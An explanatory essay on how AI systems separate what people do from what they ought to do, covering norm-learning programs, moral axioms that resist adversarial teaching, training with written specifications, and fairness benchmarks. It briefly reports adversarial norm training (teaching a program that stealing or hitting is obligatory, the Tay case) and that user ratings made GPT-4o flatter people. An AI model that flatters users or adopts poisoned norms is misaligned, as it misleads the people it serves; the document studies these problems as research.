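A program that learns from police officers' habits can mistake what officers tolerate for what the law allows. Olson and Forbus's 2021 program, which learns norms from English sentences, guards against this by recording how common an act is separately from whether it is allowed.

The program stores what it learns in norm frames, each with four slots. The table shows how two sentences about cheating fill the slots.

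| Slot | Possible values | After "People often cheat" | After "You should not cheat" as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | A place, or unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| Behaviour | An action or state | Cheating | Cheating |
| Evaluation | Obligatory, optional, impermissible | Empty | Impermissible |
| Prevalence | Continuously, often, sometimes, rarely, never | Often | Often |

A frame needs a behaviour and at least one of the last two slots. When the program reads the second sentence, it finds the existing frame for cheating and adds to it. The finished frame contains a descriptive norm (people often cheat) and an opposing injunctive norm (cheating is impermissible). Some other researchers define a norm as an instruction that enough people both follow and demand of one another. Under that definition, a ban on cheating would stop being a norm once enough people cheated.

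The wording of a sentence determines which slot it fills. "Often" and "rarely" fill the slot for prevalence, while "should", "may" and "do not" fill the slot for evaluation. The program treats "You can eat on the bus" as meaning that eating there is optional, assuming that a speaker who thought it was required would have said so.

### Combining what people say

People disagree, so the program needs a way to combine their statements. Olson and Forbus use Dempster-Shafer theory, which is related to probability theory but lets some belief stay uncommitted. They imagine a child at a restaurant who sees another child throw peanut shells on the floor while nobody objects. Throwing shells might be optional there or even obligatory. The theory can assign belief to "optional or obligatory" without dividing it between the two.

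Suppose a driving instructor says that drivers must not roll through the stop sign, and a cousin says that they may. The learner trusts the instructor more, so it assigns 0.8 to "impermissible" on the instructor's word and leaves 0.2 as "unknown", which covers all three answers. For the cousin, it assigns 0.5 to "optional" and 0.5 to "unknown". These numbers are invented. Multiplying each of the instructor's numbers by each of the cousin's gives four products.

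| | Cousin: optional (0.5) | Cousin: unknown (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| **Instructor: impermissible (0.8)** | Contradiction, 0.4 | Impermissible, 0.4 |
| **Instructor: unknown (0.2)** | Optional, 0.1 | Unknown, 0.1 |

Dempster's rule discards the contradiction and scales up the rest:

m(C) = [ sum of m₁(A) × m₂(B) over all A and B that overlap in exactly C ] / (1 − K)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the amounts assigned based on each person's statement, and K is the conflict, 0.4. Dividing the other three products by 0.6 gives about 0.67 for "impermissible", 0.17 for "optional" and 0.17 for "unknown".

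The direct support for "impermissible" is therefore 0.67. Its plausibility, which also includes the uncommitted part, is 0.83. Olson and Forbus's program accepts an answer only if the midpoint of the two is at least 0.9. Here the midpoint is 0.75, so the program would not accept that rolling is impermissible, though it could report this as the best-supported answer.

Now suppose 900 people tell the program that drivers often roll through. The program records their statements in the prevalence slot, which has its own set of possible answers and its own evidence. The evaluation slot stays at 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17, however many more people say the same. But frequency can affect the evaluation slot indirectly, if some speakers approve of rolling through only because everybody does it.

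The rule also has a drawback as a way of recording opinion. By default, the program assigns 0.9 to whatever a sentence states and leaves 0.1 unknown, so a single sentence is enough for acceptance, with a midpoint of 0.95. If one person says that rolling is impermissible and two say that it is optional, "optional" receives about 0.91 and the program accepts it. The same happens with 500 against 501. With 700 drivers against rolling and 300 for it, the program would rate "impermissible" as practically certain, and the result would not show that 300 drivers disagreed. The rule treats each person's statement as evidence about a single correct answer, which makes sense if people are reporting a written rule, but not if they hold different views.

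### How well the program worked

Olson and Forbus tested the program on 100 sentences that introduce norms, half about what people should or may do and half about what people commonly do. The researchers wrote some of these sentences and simplified others from etiquette books and websites. They also used 135 sentences that introduce no norm. Some came from simplified encyclopedia articles, and others were meant to mislead the program, such as "Karli yelled in the library", which resembles a rule against yelling but describes one event.

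The program built frames for all 100 norm sentences and wrongly built them for four of the others. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.98. The program then correctly answered all 94 of the researchers' questions, 47 about evaluations and 47 about frequencies.

These questions were about the sentences it had just learned, so the test shows that the program can store statements in the right slot and retrieve them. It doesn't show how the program would handle ordinary conversation, since each sentence described a simple action and at most a simple place. The program also learns how common an act is only from general statements, so a hundred reports of individual people yelling in libraries would leave the prevalence slot empty.

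### Why separate slots are not enough

The evaluation slot holds reported judgements, so both slots contain descriptive inputs. The design prevents a common act from counting as permissible merely because it is common, but if the program's teachers say "You should steal", it will store stealing as obligatory. Olson and Forbus acknowledge that the program cannot criticise the norms it learns and that it might pick up, for example, outdated gender standards and racial stereotypes.

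Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, argues that such a program can be right about morality only by luck. If it learns from decent people that hitting others is wrong, it would have learned the opposite just as readily from Twitter users like those who taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Learning a convention, such as wearing a suit to meetings, doesn't involve this kind of luck, because there is no deeper standard that the convention could have failed to meet.

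Olson therefore wants a machine to answer two questions separately: what a population thinks should be done, and what should be done. A troll's remark is evidence about what the population thinks. To answer the second question, the machine has to trace a norm back to a moral principle that does not depend on testimony.

### Axioms that testimony cannot overturn

Olson and Forbus (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, added such principles to their program. There are five. Four are prohibitions, against harming an agent, hindering freedom, unfairness and hindering access to resources. The fifth is an obligation to help others. The program applies them through its background knowledge, as in this example:

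1. Harming an agent is impermissible.
2. A dog is an agent, and kicking an agent is a way of harming it.
3. Therefore kicking a dog is impermissible.

The program first looks for a derivation like this, and relies on testimony only if it finds none. Its verdict therefore stays the same no matter how many people say that kicking dogs is good.

To test the axioms, the researchers adapted the moral-conventional task, which psychologists use to study moral development. An interviewer describes a transgression, such as a child hitting their brother or a boy entering the girls' bathroom, and asks whether the act would be all right if an authority allowed it. Research has found that people's judgements about moral transgressions depend less on authority than their judgements about conventional ones do, and Elliot Turiel and others argued that even young children make this distinction.

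Olson and Forbus collected 109 acts from earlier studies and created an "Inverted World" by reversing the usual verdict on each. In this world, people say that hitting others and eating with your fingers are both obligatory. They taught the reversed verdicts to two versions of the program, one with the axioms and one without. A good learner should reject the reversed moral verdicts but adopt the reversed conventions.

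| Type of act | Number of acts | Correct with axioms | Correct without axioms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral, covered by a prohibition | 27 | 27 | 0 |
| Moral, covered by the obligation to help | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Conventional | 75 | 74 | 75 |

The zeros are expected because the version without axioms can use only the information it is given. The result of 27 out of 27 is better evidence because the program had to find a link between each act and an axiom. In two cases it found a different axiom from the one the researchers expected. In one of them, it classed coercing someone with a gun as harm instead of a restriction of freedom.

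The researchers made the test somewhat easier, though. They added missing concepts for the axioms to the program's knowledge base. Where earlier studies disagreed about whether an act was moral or conventional, they chose the label that fitted their axioms. The program might have made more errors on a list of acts that somebody else had classified.

The program's one mistake about conventions was that it did not accept that talking back to a teacher was allowed, because it had linked the act to harm.

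The failures with helping have a logical cause. Kicking someone always harms them, so a ban on harming covers kicking. Sharing is a way of helping, but an obligation to help does not imply an obligation to share, because a person could help in some other way. The program therefore had no basis for rejecting teachers' claims that sharing was wrong. Olson and Forbus suggest writing more specific obligations, such as donating once a year, or having the program work out whether failing to share would violate one of the prohibitions.

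The researchers ignored the prevalence slot in this experiment because they were interested only in what is permissible. Olson's later norm frames omit that slot. The experiment shows that axioms can protect moral verdicts from false teaching, but it adds nothing to the 2021 evidence about storing frequency separately.

### Learning what a population believes

Testimony is still the right kind of evidence for what a population believes. Olson and Forbus (2024), in *Normative Testimony and Belief Functions*, develop a formal theory for this purpose and call it descriptive ethics. They imagine a visitor to an island of people called the Flarps. A friend, Mary, whispers in the library that nobody has to wear shoes in public. Later Demarcus, a barista whose boss has just scolded him, shouts at a customer to put shoes on.

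The visitor considers how often she would state her real opinion in each situation. She gives Mary's remark a reliability of 0.9 and Demarcus's only 0.3, because he was under pressure. Mary's remark means that wearing shoes is either optional or impermissible, while Demarcus's means that it is obligatory. Dempster's rule gives about 0.86 to Mary's answer, 0.04 to Demarcus's and 0.10 to "unknown". The midpoint for Mary's answer is about 0.91, just enough for the visitor to accept it.

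This treats speakers more carefully than giving every sentence 0.9. But a machine has never been scolded by a boss, and Olson and Forbus admit they do not know how it could start making such estimates.

They also correct two faults in the way Dempster's rule handles testimony. If a listener trusts one speaker completely, the rule discards any testimony that contradicts that speaker, so the new version always leaves some doubt. The original rule also lets a listener become more certain by counting the same statement twice, and the new version counts it once. One person could still flood the system with new statements, so they plan to consider using only each person's latest. These changes would not preserve the views of the 300 dissenting drivers, because the theory still produces a single answer for the whole population.

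The theory also leaves out the kind of inference that protected the dog. A population may believe that harming people is impermissible without believing that war is, even though war involves harming people, because people are not always consistent. A program that inferred the second belief from the first could misreport what the population believes. A program that reasons from its own moral axioms should conclude that war is impermissible, unless another principle overrides this conclusion. This difference is a good practical reason to keep reporting people's moral beliefs separate from moral reasoning.

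The 2021 program did not clearly store how common an act is apart from whether it is allowed. Its numbers represented moral trust in the speaker, and Olson and Forbus observe that a program using them could not learn the norms of an immoral population because it would trust the people too little. The new theory is meant to let a program learn a population's norms whether or not they are correct. Its authors warn against using it to guide a machine's actions without explicit moral guardrails.

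### Norms that change

People also change their minds and add exceptions, which can create conflicts between norms. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024), in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, proposed logical rules for detecting and resolving these conflicts. They applied a version of the rules to an assistant called SocialBot in a preprint, *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026). SocialBot tells users about one another's likes and dislikes, but only if the person concerned permits it.

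They explain the rules with the example of a woman called Karli, who says "Do not share my medical records" and later "You may tell my husband what prescriptions I'm taking." The second statement creates an exception to the first. If she had given the permission before the ban, the ban would cancel it. In general, a permission survives a conflicting ban only if it came later and covers no more than the ban does. If Karli has said nothing, SocialBot assumes sharing is forbidden.

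SocialBot answered correctly in all 1,536 artificial conversations the researchers tested it on. In one of them, Plato says that he likes juice and soda, then adds "Do not share my preferences about drinks with Socrates" and "You may share my preferences about juice." When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the right answer is "I can't say." The permission extends beyond the ban because it covers telling anyone about juice, not just Socrates, so the ban applies wherever the two overlap.

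The researchers supplied the right answers themselves, so the perfect score shows that the program carries out their rules, not that users would agree with the results. A real Plato, for example, might have meant to let Socrates hear about the juice. The test covered only one kind of action, sharing preferences, and SocialBot cannot weigh one person's norms against another's.

SocialBot treats testimony as a standard for action, despite the warning in the 2024 theory, but it relies on a much better bridge premise, that an assistant should respect people's wishes about their own information. It stores each user's norms separately. If 999 users let it share their tastes and Karli does not, their permission has no effect on what it may say about her. This works because Karli has a special authority over her own information, which nobody has over whether hitting people is wrong.

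### Who chooses the axioms

The people who build the system write its moral axioms. In 2022, Olson considered the objection that these axioms are testimony too, and that the design only gives the programmers' word a higher status than everyone else's. He compared this to the view that acts are right because God commands them, with the programmers in the place of God.

Olson replies in his doctoral dissertation, *A Formal Theory of Norms* (Olson, 2025), that the axioms should be few and very abstract, so that they depend less on one society's outlook. He adds that the people who write them should reason behind John Rawls's veil of ignorance, choosing principles as if they did not know their own place in society. He thinks this reply may only partly answer the objection.

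Abstract axioms are easier to agree on, but applying them depends more on background knowledge. Most people accept that harming others is wrong, but they disagree about what counts as harm and who can suffer it. Olson and Forbus want their system to reject the belief, reported among Brahmans in India, that eating chicken after a funeral is morally wrong because it harms a soul in the afterlife. The Brahmans could accept the axiom about harm and still disagree with the researchers about whether there is a soul to be harmed. Whoever enters the facts can therefore decide the system's verdict without changing the axioms.

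Olson thinks a machine with sensors could check factual beliefs, a safeguard that moral beliefs lack. Sensors could check whether a kick hurts a dog, but not claims about the soul. The Inverted World also contained false verdicts but no false facts. If someone removed the link between kicking and harm from the knowledge base, the axiom would no longer cover kicking, and the program would go back to accepting what people told it about kicking.

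Risk is another difficulty, because a rule either applies to an act or does not. The dissertation's drunk driving example uses the rule that driving drunk implies harming, although drunk driving is only very likely to cause death and destruction. If ten million rolling stops cause five extra injuries, a programmer who enters the rule "rolling through implies harming" bans all of them, while one who omits it leaves the question to testimony. The axiom against harm doesn't determine which programmer is right.

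Even clear harm can be permissible, as when a surgeon cuts a willing patient. Olson and Forbus welcomed such contradictions in 2023 because they draw attention to moral dilemmas. In his dissertation, Olson suggests that the axioms might produce reasons for and against an act instead of verdicts, with a human as the final judge. This is more plausible, but the hard cases then depend on that person's judgment.

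The five axioms are written down, so a reader can at least see that none of them mentions honesty. Unless the program could connect a lie to harm, unfairness or another axiom, it would treat lying as a convention, and people in the Inverted World could teach it that lying is obligatory.

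## Do language models keep the two questions apart?

Olson and Forbus gave their program one slot for how common an act is and another for whether it is allowed. A language model has no such slots. Training stores whatever the model learns in one set of numbers, called weights, and every kind of input adjusts the same weights. A user can still ask the model what drivers do at a stop sign and what they ought to do, and see whether the answers differ.

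### How the three inputs enter training

Training begins with an enormous collection of text. The model predicts how each passage continues, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the real continuation more probable. The collection includes drivers' accounts of how they drive, columnists' complaints about them and the traffic code itself. At this stage even the traffic code is a descriptive input, since the model learns what the code requires without a commitment to follow it.

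Learning to predict text does not make a model confuse what people do with what they ought to do. "Most drivers" and "drivers must" usually lead to different continuations, so a model that ignored the difference would predict badly. A program that only counts rolling cars has no such cue.

Developers next train the model on preference data, which mix raters' tastes, their moral views and the company's guidelines.

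A written specification adds an adopted norm. It is a document of principles that a developer trains a model to follow. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published an influential way of using one in 2022, called Constitutional AI. It has two stages:

1. The model answers a request, criticises its own answer in the light of a written principle, and rewrites it. Developers train the model on the rewritten answers.
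2. The model writes pairs of answers, and a model picks the one in each pair that fits a principle better. Developers fit a reward model to these choices and use it for reinforcement learning, as they would use one built from human ratings.

In the 2022 version, the principles governed whether answers were harmless, while human raters still judged whether they were helpful.

Suppose a principle forbids encouraging dangerous driving, and a user asks whether to bother stopping at an empty junction. The principle sets the standard, but the model that compares the answers has to judge whether "most people just roll through" encourages dangerous driving, and it learned what people consider dangerous from text they wrote. If that text describes rolling stops as harmless, the model may treat them as harmless too. Spizzirri goes further and calls the whole training signal descriptive, because it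 records only whether an output matches an instruction. But the developer still adopted that instruction as a standard.

Anthropic's early constitution was a list of separate principles. In January 2026 the company published a much longer one, which explains the reasons for its standards and relies more on the model's judgement than on fixed rules, apart from a few absolute prohibitions. Anthropic has Claude models use the document to write training examples and rank possible answers. OpenAI's Model Spec gives the most authority to OpenAI's own rules, then to the instructions of the business that builds a product on the model, and then to those of the user.

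In 2024 OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, a method of training models to reason over written policies. A model first receives a request with the relevant policy and works through the policy before answering. A second model, also given the policy, scores the results, and developers keep the good ones. They then delete the policy from the prompts and train the model on the requests, reasoning and answers, so that it has to recall the relevant rules without being shown them. Further reinforcement learning rewards answers that comply with the policy.

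After this, the policy exists both as a document that people can read and edit and as changes to the model's weights, mixed with the effects of everything else in training. A designer could drop the rule about full stops from the normative supervisor for self-driving cars by deleting a line, but deleting a line from a specification does not change a model that has already learned it. Other inputs to training can also work against the document. For example, users' ratings helped to make GPT-4o flatter people even though the Model Spec discouraged flattery.

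A developer can instead put the rules in the model's prompt every time someone uses it. The rules then stay separate from the weights and are easy to change, but how the model interprets them still depends on the weights.

### Who is likely to be picked, and who should be

Researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about two people applying for one interview slot as a field service technician. The applicants had identical qualifications and differed only in race. When asked who was likely to be picked, Claude predicted the White candidate and cited documented discrimination. When asked who should be picked, it chose the other candidate. GPT-5.5 treated the two candidates equally on both questions.

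The example comes from the Normative-Descriptive Calibration Benchmark, which Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*. Its 697 scenarios cover hiring, housing, education, criminal justice, customer service and content moderation. Each describes two candidates with the same qualifications. The "privileged" candidate belongs to a group that has historically done well in that area, usually White men. The "marginalised" candidate belongs to a group that studies have found to be disadvantaged there, such as Black working-class women. Because real applications never match this exactly, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, write the scenarios.

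They asked six models both questions about every scenario, three times each, and took the majority verdict. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, classified each answer as favouring one candidate, favouring the other, or treating them equally. A human annotator checked 720 of the classifications and agreed with 98.8 per cent of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from a different company, gave the same classification in 99.2 per cent of the 720 cases it checked.

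The benchmark has three metrics:

- The Normative Engagement Rate (NER) is the share of "should" questions that receive an equal answer.
- The Normative Leakage Rate (NLR) is the share of "likely" questions that receive an equal answer.
- Normative-Descriptive Separation (NDS) is NER − NLR.

If a model treats the candidates equally in 90 per cent of its decisions and 20 per cent of its predictions, its NDS is 0.9 − 0.2, or 0.7. The word "leakage" reflects a worry that models will describe the world as fair because it ought to be. For example, a housing charity might want to know which tenants landlords are likely to turn away, so that it can help those tenants. A model that predicts equal treatment for everyone would be useless for this.

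The table gives the separation scores for two areas and the average across all six.

| Model | Hiring | Customer service | Average | Average without the instruction to select one candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.15 | +0.83 | +0.55 | +0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +0.12 | +0.98 | +0.52 | +0.76 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | −0.07 | +0.76 | +0.43 | +0.67 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.47 | +0.93 | +0.42 | +0.57 |
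| Qwen3-32B | −0.24 | +0.57 | +0.06 | +0.13 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.44 | 0.00 | −0.14 | +0.02 |

The two Claude models have the highest averages, and their margins of error overlap. In customer service, Claude Opus 4.6 treated the candidates equally in every decision but in only 2 per cent of its predictions. GPT-5.5 treated them equally in every decision and every prediction there, so its separation was zero.

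GPT-5.5's average was negative because the two prompts ended differently, not because the model reversed the two questions. In 255 scenarios, including all those about hiring and housing, the "should" prompt ended with "You must select one candidate," but the "likely" prompt did not. GPT-5.5 predicted equal treatment in all 150 hiring scenarios, but selected a candidate in 66 of them when told to, and each selection lowered its score. Without the instruction, its average rose to +0.02.

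A model can give an equal answer to these 255 questions only by disobeying the prompt, so the metric rewards disobedience. Disobeying may be right when two applicants are identical, but it doesn't show that the model can tell a prediction from a decision. When the researchers removed the instruction, the share of equal decisions rose from 22 to 94 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 4 to 76 per cent for GPT-OSS 120B. The last column of the table is a better guide to whether models keep the two questions apart.

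The scores also differ from those on BBQ, an older set of multiple-choice questions that tests whether models rely on social stereotypes. All six models scored between 91 and 95 per cent on BBQ, and GPT-5.5 scored highest. Bhargava and colleagues found clear differences in NDS between 13 of the 15 pairs of models, compared with 7 for BBQ accuracy. They accept that this doesn't prove their benchmark measures something BBQ misses.

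### What a high score leaves out

NDS depends only on how often a model treats the candidates equally, not on whether its predictions are correct. A program would get a perfect score of +1 if, whatever the scenario, it predicted success for the first candidate on the page and answered "treat them equally" when asked to decide.

The accuracy of the models' predictions could matter a good deal. Most models usually predicted that the privileged candidate would do better, in line with the documented disparities. But when Claude Opus 4.6 predicted a difference between candidates in education, it favoured the marginalised one about four times out of five. Those predictions may reflect scholarships for disadvantaged students, or they may be wrong. The benchmark has no record of real outcomes to check them against.

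Making the same prediction for both candidates can also be reasonable caution. A model that knows only that they are identical on paper may have too little evidence about this particular employer to predict a difference. Bhargava and colleagues count all such answers as leakage, but acknowledge that some may not deserve that label.

The average can hide changes in opposite directions. Qwen3-32B switched between equal and unequal treatment in 36 per cent of scenarios, depending on the question. In 21 per cent it predicted a difference but decided equally, and in 15 per cent it predicted no difference but decided unequally. Its separation across all scenarios was only +0.06 because the second share is subtracted from the first.

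In the technician example, Claude Opus 4.6 predicted that the White candidate would be picked but recommended the other one. These answers clearly separate prediction from decision, but the scenario added nothing to the model's score because both answers treated the candidates unequally.

### Wording and order

To test how much the results depended on particular words, the researchers used a simpler prompt and 20 scenarios from each area. One question began "You are the sole decision maker" and asked what outcome each person should get. The other asked what each was most likely to get "in the real world".

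Removing "should" changed the average scores by less than 0.03, presumably because the phrase about the decision maker already made the purpose clear. Removing "likely" had a larger effect. GPT-OSS 120B fell from +0.51 to +0.06, and Claude Opus 4.6 fell from +0.83 to +0.55, which took it from first place to third. Mistral Large 3 barely changed and moved into first place. No model's average changed sign.

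Without "likely", the question becomes what outcome each person gets in the real world. Models often answered it as if asked for a fair decision. The fall shows that GPT-OSS 120B separated the two questions mainly when the wording told it to. It doesn't show that the model cannot make predictions, since a person might also hesitate over the question. Users rarely word their questions so carefully. Someone who types "two applicants, same CV, who gets the flat?" has not said whether they want a forecast or advice.

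Giving the candidates names also changed the scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score dropped from +0.55 to +0.44, and its hiring score became slightly negative. Bhargava and colleagues therefore recommend using NDS only to compare models on the same prompt.

The order of the candidates mattered most when a model had to pick one. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked someone for a job, it chose whoever came first about 90 per cent of the time across both orders. It chose the privileged candidate about 84 per cent of the time when that candidate came first, but only about 5 per cent of the time when the researchers reversed the order. The main experiment always put the privileged candidate first, so its result alone looks like straightforward prejudice.

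All six models favoured the candidate presented first in these forced choices. After averaging over both orders, the researchers found that all six also favoured the marginalised candidate in hiring, Sonnet only slightly and others more strongly. Reversing the order affected NDS less, changing it by at most 0.15 and leaving the ranking of the models unchanged.

An employer who used one of these models to choose between equal candidates would favour whoever came first in the file, perhaps for years, and might mistake the results for a considered judgement. A place on a list is neither a fact about how employers behave nor a reason to hire someone, so choosing at random would be fairer.

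### Whether equal treatment is the right target

Bhargava and colleagues chose equal treatment as the standard for decisions because the candidates have the same qualifications. American anti-discrimination law takes a similar approach to individual cases. But the researchers acknowledge that other theories of justice disagree. A supporter of affirmative action might think that an employer choosing between equally qualified applicants should favour the one whose group has suffered discrimination. Followers of John Rawls might reach the same conclusion from his principle that inequalities should benefit the worst off.

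The benchmark's standard is thus a norm the researchers adopted, not one they could have found in the data about disparities. They argue that NDS remains meaningful whichever theory is right, because it measures whether a model treats the two questions differently and not whom it favours. This is only partly true. A model that always predicts that the privileged candidate will win, and always chooses the marginalised one on principle, keeps the questions apart perfectly but scores zero. NDS can detect a separation only if the model's standard of fairness is equal treatment.

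Treating groups equally also gives the wrong answer to some questions. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, object to the assumption that a fair model should always ignore race and sex. Compulsory military service in the United States applies only to men, so a model that treats men and women alike on this question gets the law wrong. Calling a Muslim person a terrorist may do more harm than calling a girl one, so a model that assesses harm needs to account for who the target is.

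They distinguish between tests of facts (descriptive), tests of values (normative), and tests of associations between groups and other things (correlation). The military example is descriptive, although it is about a law. Whether women should have to serve is a normative question, and people who agree about what the law says could answer it either way.

Wang and colleagues built a benchmark of 16,000 questions from eight scenarios and tested ten models. They found that awareness of relevant differences is separate from other aspects of fairness, and that existing methods of reducing bias may backfire. This could happen if developers reward a model for treating groups alike whenever a question mentions them, because the model may learn to do so even when a user asks about a real difference. GPT-5.5's predictions of equal treatment fit this pattern, though the calibration benchmark does not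 establish what caused them.

Wang and colleagues' benchmark has separate questions about facts and values, so a model could do badly on one set because those questions happened to be harder. Bhargava and colleagues avoid this problem by asking both questions about the same two people. But group membership is irrelevant to merit in all their scenarios, so their benchmark cannot test whether a model takes a group difference into account when it should.

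### Samples that drift towards an ideal

The benchmarks ask openly for a fact or a judgement. A model may mix the two more readily when a question is vaguer. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Value Biases*, tested this by asking GPT-4 three separate questions about each of a range of topics. For television, they asked how many hours a day the average person watches, how many hours would be ideal, and what number came to mind first. They called the last answer a sample and measured how far it had moved from the average towards the ideal:

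drift = (average − sample) / (average − ideal)

A drift of 0 means the sample equals the average, and a drift of 1 means it equals the ideal. In one set of runs, GPT-4 gave an average of 3.5 hours, an ideal of 2 and a sample of 2.5. The drift is 1/1.5, or about 0.67, so the sample was about two-thirds of the way from the average to the ideal.

In this first version of the experiment, GPT-4's samples fell on the ideal side of the average for 24 of 36 topics, but the individual answers make this less impressive. They included 3.7 calories a day, 3.2 hours of sleep a night and a 3.35 per cent rate of cheating in exams. GPT-4 seems to have given a small number whatever the topic. Most of the topics were things of which less is better, such as lies and sugary drinks, so small numbers usually counted as drift towards the ideal. A program that answered 3.3 to every question would have been on the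 ideal side for 26 topics.

The researchers published a much stronger version as *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2025). They used 500 topics and no longer asked for the first number that came to mind. Instead, they asked GPT-4 questions such as "What is the number of hours of TV a person watches in a day?" The sample fell on the ideal side for 304 (68 per cent) of the 444 topics where they could measure a direction. They expected about half if the ideal had no influence.

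That expectation is open to question, because a few high values can raise an average above what most people do. Suppose ten people tell 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 4, 10 and 26 lies in a week. The average is 5, but eight of the ten tell fewer. A model that picked one of them at random would land below the average, on the same side as an ideal of zero, eight times out of ten, even if it had no tendency towards honesty. For activities that people ought to do more of, such as exercise, the same effect would work against the theory, so the overall size of the effect depends on the mix of topics.

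Sivaprasad and colleagues averaged ten answers for each topic. This should reduce the problem if the answers vary as people do, but they may not. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when every option should have been equally likely, models gave the same option in more than 94 per cent of calls. If a model keeps repeating the most typical number of lies, averaging more of its answers will still give a figure below the human average.

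An experiment with an invented hobby avoids the difficulty. The researchers told GPT-4 about "glubbing" and listed how many hours a week 100 people did it, with the numbers spread evenly around an average of about 45. One version of the prompt said that glubbing was healthy and gave higher grades to people who did more of it, another gave higher grades to people who did less, and a neutral version favoured neither. GPT-4's samples moved towards the end with the better grades, but when the researchers asked for the average, its answers stayed close to the true one.

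This is better evidence, because only the grades and the remarks about health changed. It is also consistent with what happened when Bhargava and colleagues removed "likely". GPT-4 could report the fact when asked directly, but the stated value influenced its answer to a looser question. However, the prompt had just stated that more glubbing was better, so the experiment shows how a model uses values it has recently read and is weaker evidence about values that come from training.

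Sivaprasad and colleagues think that such drift could be dangerous in medicine. They had GPT-4 act as a doctor and decide how many weeks patients with various symptoms needed before discharge. In 26 of 35 cases, its answer differed from the average recovery time it gave separately, in the direction of the ideal time, which was usually shorter. Some influence from values would be proper, because choosing a discharge date is partly a decision. But how fast patients heal doesn't depend on what is desirable, and a hospital that planned its beds around these answers could send people home too early.

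The researchers also compared GPT-4 with people who had answered similar questions, and the correlation between the amounts of drift was −0.02, practically zero. They conclude that models' ideals may differ from ours. The correlation is weak support for this because it compares how far answers moved, not the ideals themselves. A person and a model could both give zero as the ideal number of lies and still give quite different numbers as examples.

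### Where the ideals come from

Developers would benefit from knowing which input supplies the ideal. If it came from a written specification, they could look for the relevant passage and change it. Sivaprasad and colleagues compared five of Meta's Llama models before and after the additional training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The untuned versions have learned only from text, with no raters or specification.

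Samples from the untuned versions already leaned towards the ideal, although the smallest model's lean could have been chance. In all five pairs, the tuned version leaned more strongly. The share of samples on the ideal side rose from 61 to 72 per cent for Llama-3-8b and from 73 to 78 per cent for Llama-3-70b. Larger models also tended to lean more.

So at least part of the effect comes from text that people wrote. One possible reason is that people mix what is common with what is good when they describe what is normal, as Bear and Knobe argued. GPT-4 did something similar when the researchers asked it to rate descriptions of teachers, grandmothers, cars and so on. Its rating of how good an example each one was usually lay on the ideal side of its rating of how average that example was. A model that learned to predict human descriptions would reproduce this pattern without anyone adopting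 a norm.

Tuning then adds raters' choices and the developer's principles, and the comparison cannot separate their effects. *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025) lists the origin of the ideals as an open question. It also reports that prompting models to correct the bias reduced it but did not remove it.

### Different answers from the same weights

A model that answers "likely" and "should" questions differently might represent how employers behave separately from how they ought to behave, and use whichever the question is about. Or it might have learned that text containing "should" tends to continue with remarks about fairness, while text containing "likely" tends to continue with statistics. Either model could score +0.55 on the benchmark. Bhargava and colleagues describe NDS as a measure of behaviour and make no claim about a model's internal reasoning.

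The distinction matters most when only one of the two answers should change. Suppose a legislature abolishes the requirement to stop fully, and a developer trains a model on the new code. On the day the law takes effect, the model's answer about what drivers are legally required to do should change, but its estimate that 90 per cent of drivers roll through the sign should not. If the estimate also changed, the two answers would depend on something in common that they should not, even if the model had always worded them differently. The benchmarks compare answers from finished models, so they do not test for this.

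## How could an outsider check that the two inputs stay apart?

Nobody could tell by watching a self-driving car halt at every stop sign whether it is following the traffic code or has learned from careful drivers. The calibration benchmark has the same limit, because Bhargava and colleagues compared answers from finished models. To find out where a verdict came from, an auditor has to look at the inputs and see what happens when one of them changes.

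The designs that store norms separately from data, such as the normative supervisor and Olson and Forbus's norm frames, point to three requirements for an audit. Their designers do not list them together, so the list is a summary of what the designs have in common:

1. Each input has a label that states its role. A count of rolling cars is evidence about drivers, while the traffic code is a standard for the car.
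2. An auditor can trace each verdict to a norm and to the facts that make the norm apply. In Kim and colleagues' hybrid design, for instance, a test proposition states the fact that matters.
3. Changing one input changes only what that input is allowed to change.

Some facts about behaviour should affect what a car does, so designers have to decide in advance which changes to allow. For example, if the adopted norm is to choose the safest manoeuvre, whether the car should wait for a gap in traffic may depend on how local people drive. If nobody writes down the allowed changes before the test, a developer can excuse almost any result afterwards.

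### The stop-sign test

Suppose a developer claims that a self-driving car predicts other drivers from traffic records and takes the rules for its own driving from the traffic code. To check this, an auditor prepares two sets of records, one in which 900 of 1,000 drivers roll through a stop sign and one in which only 100 do. She also prepares two traffic codes, one that requires a full stop and one that allows rolling through at walking pace. The developer trains the system from scratch on each of the four combinations. The auditor then asks each version how likely the next driver is to roll through and whether the car itself must stop.

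| Drivers who roll in the records | Traffic code | Correct forecast for the next driver | Correct verdict for the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Requires a full stop | 90% likely to roll | Must stop |
| 10% | Requires a full stop | 10% likely to roll | Must stop |
| 90% | Allows rolling | 90% likely to roll | May roll |
| 10% | Allows rolling | 10% likely to roll | May roll |

The auditor needs to change both inputs. A car that imitates drivers fails when the records of drivers' behaviour change, because it goes from usually rolling to usually stopping. A car with a fixed instruction to stop at every sign passes that test but fails when the traffic code changes, which shows that its duty to stop never came from the code.

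A new law would eventually change how people drive, and the forecast should then change too. The auditor keeps the records fixed to exclude this effect. If the system also learns from interviews, she has to keep those fixed as well, or vary them separately. She should also have the developer train the system several times on identical inputs, because the resulting models can differ slightly. If the probability of "must stop" varies by two percentage points between these runs, a one-point shift after the records change is not evidence that the records affected it.

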